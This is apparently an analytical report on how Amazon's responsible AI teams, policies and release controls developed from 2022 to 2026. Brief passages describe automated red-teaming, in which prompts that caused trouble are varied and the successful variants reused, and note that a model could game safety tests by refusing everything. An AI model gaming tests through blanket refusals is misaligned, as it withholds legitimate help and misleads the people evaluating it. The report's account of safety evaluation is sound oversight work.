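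In his essay, Kearns explains how a watermark could work in text. At each step the developer secretly divides the possible next words into a green half and a red half, and the model picks only green words. A person who does not know the lists would have a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about 1 in 1,000, of writing ten green words in a row. A long passage of green words is therefore strong evidence that a model wrote it.

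AWS also announced five more Service Cards that November, including its first for a large language model, Titan Text. A single headline figure like Transcribe's 92 percent does not suit such models. *Amazon Titan Text Premier*, the card for a related model, tells customers to define and measure effectiveness themselves, partly because safety depends on the test prompts as well as the model. This advice is reasonable, but it leaves more of the testing to customers.

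### The growing list of qualities

The company's published lists of responsible AI qualities give a rough measure of how the work expanded.

| Date | Publisher and document | Qualities listed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | AWS, launch of the Service Cards | Six: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, robustness, governance, transparency |
| November 2023 | AWS, re:Invent announcement | Eight: safety and controllability added, and robustness widened to "veracity and robustness" |
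| May 2024 | AWS, responsible AI web page | The original six |
| Mid-2024 | AWS, job advertisement for the science team | Safety and controllability included, but not veracity or governance |
| December 2024 | Amazon Science, article on Nova | The same eight as in November 2023 |
| November 2025 | AWS, Responsible AI Lens | Ten: the same topics, with two pairs split |
| July 2026 | Amazon, job advertisement | The same ten |

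The six qualities of 2022 were still the standard list in early 2023. AWS most likely added three new ones, safety, controllability and veracity, in autumn 2023. Safety means preventing misuse and harmful output, controllability means the ability to monitor and steer a system, and veracity means factually correct output. Amazon said in its October submission that it tested Titan for all three, but it still used the old list of six to describe the Service Cards. AWS may have edited the November announcement later, since it contains a newer product name. But a post on AWS Community dated 29 November 2023 also mentions veracity, which supports the autumn date.

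AWS expanded the list from eight items to ten by separating privacy from security, and veracity from robustness. Governance had been on the list since 2022. AWS first defined it as the processes an organisation uses to define, implement and enforce responsible AI practices. By December 2024 it meant bringing best practices into the AI supply chain, which includes the companies that deploy a model as well as those that provide it. The new definition covers more organisations but no longer mentions enforcement.

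AWS did not update its lists consistently, so they do not show exactly when the team's duties changed. The web page still listed six qualities in May 2024, and a later version of the page, *Responsible AI*, still listed eight in August 2026. AWS calls the qualities in the later version "technical properties inherent in every AI system", which may explain why some concerns from 2023, such as copyright, cheating and job losses, never became separate items.

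### The second science team, in Amazon AGI

Amazon AGI, the organisation that develops the company's own large models, built the Nova models that Amazon announced in December 2024. It had its own responsible AI scientists under Rahul Gupta, a senior science manager. Gupta and researchers on his team had previously worked on Amazon's voice assistant at Alexa AI. He said in Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* that the company had "developed some muscle" there in writing policies, putting them into practice and checking whether they worked. Amazon offered Alexa directly to households, so it controlled more of the finished product than AWS does when a hospital builds on Transcribe.

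Gupta's team works on the models while they are being made. In pretraining, when a model learns language from a huge collection of text, the scientists add material about safety, security and fairness. They might turn a privacy policy into exercises in which the model explains the policy and judges whether certain actions would break it. Chentao Ye, who works on this stage, argues against removing all harmful material, because a model that has not been trained on a harmful idea will not recognise it later. The team is exploring ways to restore some of this material with an explanation of why it is harmful.

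The next stage, post-training, teaches the model how to respond. The model writes several answers to an unsafe or borderline request, and people rank them by how helpful they are and how well they follow Amazon's policies. The scientists use these rankings to train a second model that scores new answers, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. The scientists can also use another language model to score the answers against written criteria.

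The evaluation scientists then collect prompts that are likely to make the model break a policy. They also count unnecessary refusals, because a model could pass every safety test by refusing to answer anything. Amazon developed more than 300 red-teaming techniques for the first Nova models, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI*. One model automatically wrote variations on prompts that had caused trouble, and the successful variations became the starting point for the next round. Outside firms tested for hate speech and political misinformation, and others helped develop tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The article does not give the attacks' success rate.

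Some of the scientists work on rarer but more serious dangers, such as an amateur using a model to make a weapon or launch a cyberattack. Automated tests first measure the model's knowledge. If it scores above a threshold, outside experts judge whether it has become dangerous. *Building trust into AI* is undated, so some of these methods may be newer than the first Nova models.

The scientists train the models to follow policies written by a separate policy and product team under Claire O'Brien Rajkumar. That team considers what could go wrong with a planned product, such as deepfakes from an image generator, and bases the policies on those risks. It also oversees red teaming and reviews some of the output by hand.

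Hallinan's team had a broader but less direct role. AWS advertised in mid-2024 for scientists to advance "the science and practice of responsible AI" while working with the teams behind its services, which ranged from face matching to medical notes. According to the Transcribe card, the responsible AI experts' role was consultation and assessment. Gupta's scientists worked on far fewer products but could change a model's behaviour by changing its training.

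The two areas of work overlapped in Bedrock, where AWS sold the Nova models. AWS published Service Cards for the models in December 2024 (AWS, 2024), so its staff must have obtained information about them from Amazon AGI. There is no public information on how the two teams divided this work or who gave final approval for Nova's release.

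## From an AWS team to a company-wide one, 2025 to 2026

By early 2025 Amazon had at least two groups of responsible AI scientists, Hallinan's in AWS and Gupta's in Amazon AGI. In a November 2025 filing to the OECD, the company described how such groups fit together. It made the filing under the Hiroshima process, a voluntary G7 scheme for developers of advanced AI.

### What Amazon told the OECD

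Amazon wrote that a "dedicated Responsible AI Governance team" is central to how it manages AI risks. The governance team works with responsible AI teams across the company to keep policies consistent and current, and to get people to comply with them. The responsible AI teams write requirements for "builder teams", Amazon's term for any internal team that makes a product or system. They also assess each builder team's progress against those requirements and Amazon's eight responsible AI qualities.

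Amazon added that the assessments happen "as implementation continues to advance", so in late 2025 it was probably still introducing some of them. It did not explain what happens to a builder team that makes poor progress, or whether the central team can overrule the others. The filing is mainly about the Nova models, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly anyone was checking Amazon's many smaller AI systems.

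The central arrangement was at least several months old by then. Amazon had mentioned an "Amazon-wide Responsible AI Governance Program" in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, a policy published in early 2025 on severe risks from its most capable models.

Amazon also told the OECD that it trains relevant staff, partly through sessions designed for particular service teams. On its website, Amazon reports "tens of thousands" of hours of responsible AI training, and it has also said that it has tens of thousands of builders. If the training went mainly to them, they have averaged about ten hours each at most, and perhaps much less.

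### The central team's job advertisements

AWS closed Clarify to new customers in July 2026. By late that month, Amazon was recruiting for a team whose remit extended beyond AWS, which it called "Amazon's central Responsible AI team" in an advertisement for a scientist. It was also seeking a senior product manager and, by early September, a software engineer. The copies of the advertisements on AbilityLinks, an outside job board, are undated, so the hiring may have begun earlier.

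The scientist's job closely resembles one that AWS had advertised by June 2024 for its own responsible AI team. Its description also shares wording with Amazon's *Principal Applied Scientist Responsible AI* (2025), a 5 February 2025 advertisement for a more senior AWS job.

| | AWS scientist, by June 2024 | AWS principal scientist, February 2025 | Central team scientist, by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
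| Team to develop | "the AWS team" | "the AWS team" | "our team" |
| Colleagues to help | AWS service teams | Service teams | Builders across Amazon |
| Purpose | "Advance the science and practice of responsible AI" | New solutions and best practices | "advance the science and practice of Responsible AI" |
| Planning | Not mentioned | "strategies, priorities and metrics" | "strategies, priorities and metrics" |
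| Contacts | "Liase with internal and external stakeholders" | Not mentioned | "liase with internal and external stakeholders" |

The first and last advertisements both misspell "liaise", so whoever wrote the 2026 text very probably started from an AWS one. The phrase about science and practice also appears in Hallinan's biographies.

Amazon most likely gave the AWS science team, or a large part of it, responsibility for the whole company. Besides the copied text, the jobs are similar, and the central team includes Amazon Scholars, as the AWS group did. This is still an inference, as Amazon does not appear to have announced a move. A few members of the AWS team could instead have started a new team and taken the wording with them, or a manager elsewhere could have borrowed it.

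If the team did move, it probably moved between November 2025 and July 2026. A fuller copy of the February 2025 advertisement, Amazon's *Principal Applied Scientist*, was still online in October 2025, although job boards often leave old notices up. TEDAI listed Hallinan as "Director Responsible AI, AWS" that year, and AWS still used a similar title in November. Since the central governance team already existed by then, the AWS scientists may have joined it rather than replaced it.

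It is also unclear who leads the central team. Hallinan and Jodi Marlette are both possibilities. By August 2026, Marlette's title was director of responsible AI at Amazon, according to *Jodi Marlette*, a biography published by NACD, an American association of company directors. She leads AI governance strategy and regulatory compliance in more than 40 jurisdictions and has advised Amazon's board. She previously held senior roles at JPMorgan Chase, the stock exchange operator NYSE Euronext, and FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

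Marlette's duties fit the governance team in the OECD filing better than a group of research scientists. She may run governance while Hallinan or someone else runs the science. Neither biography confirms this or rules it out, and Marlette's does not place her in Amazon Security.

### The link to Amazon Security

All three 2026 advertisements end with a recruiting text for Amazon Security, the organisation responsible for security across all of Amazon's businesses. This is good evidence that the jobs were in that organisation, but weaker evidence of a company-wide team, because AWS units inside Amazon Security use the same text. For example, it appears in Amazon's advertisement for a *Principal RAI Industry Specialist, AWS Compliance & Security Assurance*, which was online in April 2026. The case for a company-wide team therefore depends on how Amazon described the work.

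By November 2024 Amazon was already hiring people for its Security Assurance team to give customers assurance about AWS's responsible AI practices. Mark Ryland, a director in AWS Security, represents the company at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most capable models, according to KBI.Media's *From AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025). A move into Amazon Security would therefore have put the scientists near colleagues working on related problems.

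It would also have changed whom they answered to. An AWS executive told SiliconANGLE (2023) that Amazon had brought its separate security teams together under Steve Schmidt, the chief security officer. Schmidt reported directly to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, according to Fortune (2024). If that reporting structure was still in place in 2026, the central team reported to Jassy through Schmidt. In 2022 Hallinan probably reported to Vasi Philomin, who also ran Transcribe, one of the services the scientists assessed. The new arrangement would give the team more distance from the people who build and sell AI.

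In the product manager's advertisement, Amazon calls the team "science-led, independent advisors who prioritize enablement over enforcement". CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, expressed a similar philosophy in the KBI.Media interview, saying that the job of security is to enable others to be secure, "not necessarily to force or to coerce". He thinks that because people avoid extra work, a system that installs software updates automatically does more good than an order to install them. He called such systems "paved paths", a term Amazon also uses in the software engineer's advertisement.

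This approach works well when the safe option is also the easy one, but it helps less when a fairness test would delay a launch or its result suggests that a product should not exist. Moses said that whoever owns a product at Amazon also owns its profits and its security, which leaves the decision with the builder team unless someone more senior steps in. The advertisements do not mention any power for the central team to block a product.

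The September advertisement keeps the phrase "independent advisors" but omits the part about enforcement. It also shortens the team's description in other ways, so the omission is poor evidence of a change in policy. Amazon AGI has been more explicit about enforcement in its own hiring. Amazon's *Principal Product Manager-Technical, Responsible AI Product Policy, Artificial General Intellgence*, online by September 2025, lists the "development, implementation, and enforcement" of policies for Amazon's models as part of the job.

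### A platform to track thousands of AI systems

The product manager and the engineer would work on a new platform for AI governance. Amazon has thousands of AI systems, and it wrote that tracking their compliance with changing laws, internal rules and voluntary commitments is "impossible to manage manually". The laws include the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its requirements to the riskier ones.

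The platform would first search Amazon's computing infrastructure for AI systems and catalogue them. It would then classify each system under the relevant laws and internal rules. A tool that ranks job applicants, for instance, generally counts as high-risk under the EU Act, while a spam filter does not. Next, it would help the builder team gather evidence that the system complies. Finally, it would show any gaps to the builders and senior managers. The central team's scientists are developing AI models to do some of the classifying and to detect gaps.

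Each step depends on the one before. If the search misses a system, nobody will classify it, and if the classifier puts a hiring tool in too low a category, its builders may never learn that they need more evidence. Amazon wants the product manager to measure "compliance coverage", but that figure is reliable only if the catalogue is complete. A team could check the catalogue by looking for AI by hand in a sample of products and counting how many of those systems the platform had found.

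Amazon described the platform as a "greenfield opportunity" for a small, senior team "building from scratch", so in mid-2026 it probably had no complete and current record of its AI systems and their compliance. This suggests that company-wide oversight was less complete than a quick reading of Amazon's OECD filing from eight months earlier would imply. The filing could still be accurate, because responsible AI teams could have been assessing Nova and other important products while many smaller systems went unchecked.

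Other responsible AI teams continued alongside the central one. By August 2026 Amazon was hiring for a team that reviews privacy and AI compliance in systems affecting its employees, job candidates and contingent workers. Another group worked on trustworthy AI for Alexa, Echo and Amazon's other consumer devices. According to Amazon Science, Claire O'Brien Rajkumar's policy team in Amazon AGI consulted legal, public policy, product and security staff, and took account of the EU Act and California's AI Transparency Act. This arrangement resembles the one in the OECD filing, in which a central team coordinates and specialists work closer to the products.

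### Who can stop a frontier model

The rules on stopping a release are clearer for Amazon's most capable models. The Frontier Model Safety Framework covers three kinds of severe risk and sets a threshold for each:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model could guide someone without expertise well enough to produce and use such a weapon reliably.
- **Cyberattacks:** it could help a moderately skilled person to find valuable new weaknesses in software and automate attacks on them.
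- **Automated AI research:** it could replace human researchers and fully automate the making of frontier models that pose severe risks.

For the first two, the help must go materially beyond what people can get from other public sources, such as an internet search. Amazon can measure this with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. If 30 percent of people succeed with the model and 10 percent without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Amazon has not published a number at which uplift becomes "material", so someone would still have to judge whether 20 points is too much.

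The third threshold is so high that a model could make Amazon's researchers several times faster without crossing it, as long as the company still needed them. Amazon's main remedy, a promise not to release a dangerous model to the public without safeguards, also fits this risk less well, because a developer could use a model to automate research without ever releasing it.

Amazon first tests the limits of what a model can do. If the model crosses a threshold, the team that ran the tests must report this to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer, and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review and approve a plan for safeguards, which might include more training or filters on what users send and receive. The team then tests the model again with the safeguards in place, and senior leaders use the results to decide whether to release it.

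The testers' duty to report is valuable because the warning reaches two people outside model development. But the final decision belongs to "senior leadership", which Amazon does not define and which may include executives who want the model released. If the central responsible AI team is in Amazon Security, one of the three people who receive the warning also heads the team's organisation. The framework does not give the team a vote.

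Amazon applied the framework to Nova Premier, a model that can process text, images and video. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, covers all three risks. Its seven authors, the last of whom is Gupta, give their affiliation as "Amazon Nova Responsible AI". The evaluators therefore worked closely with the people who made the model, which gave them good access but less independence.

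Outside organisations supplied some of that independence. Amazon told the OECD that Nemesys Insights had worked on assessing weapons risks, and that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had worked on assessing automated AI research. METR had also commented on the framework while Amazon was writing it. The framework gives outside testers no say in release decisions, though they can find dangers that a company has missed.

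The framework does not cover problems such as unequal error rates in speech transcription or face matching. Amazon manages those through its broader responsible AI work, but it has not published a comparable procedure for approving releases under that work. Amazon promised to review the framework at least once a year, so the first review was due by early 2026.

### New leadership for Amazon AGI

In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced that Rohit Prasad would leave at the end of the year, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025). Prasad had led Amazon AGI, the organisation that makes these models, since 2023 and had earlier been head scientist for Alexa. Jassy put Peter DeSantis, a longtime AWS executive, in charge of a new organisation that combined Amazon AGI with the company's chipmaking and quantum computing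 research, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025).

DeSantis had worked at Amazon for more than 27 years. In a message to staff that Amazon published, Jassy praised his work on data centres, chips and EC2, AWS's computing rental service. DeSantis thus came from the infrastructure side of AI, unlike Prasad, whose background was in models.

The change probably put Gupta's team under DeSantis, since the team belonged to Amazon AGI. It probably also made DeSantis the senior vice president who hears first if a new model crosses a threshold. Amazon has not confirmed either point. Gupta still appears as the responsible AI lead for Amazon AGI in the undated Amazon Science article, which was online by May 2026.

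If the central team was in Amazon Security by then, the scientists who trained and tested Nova answered to DeSantis, and those who advised the rest of the company answered to the security chief. The two groups would have had no common manager below Jassy.
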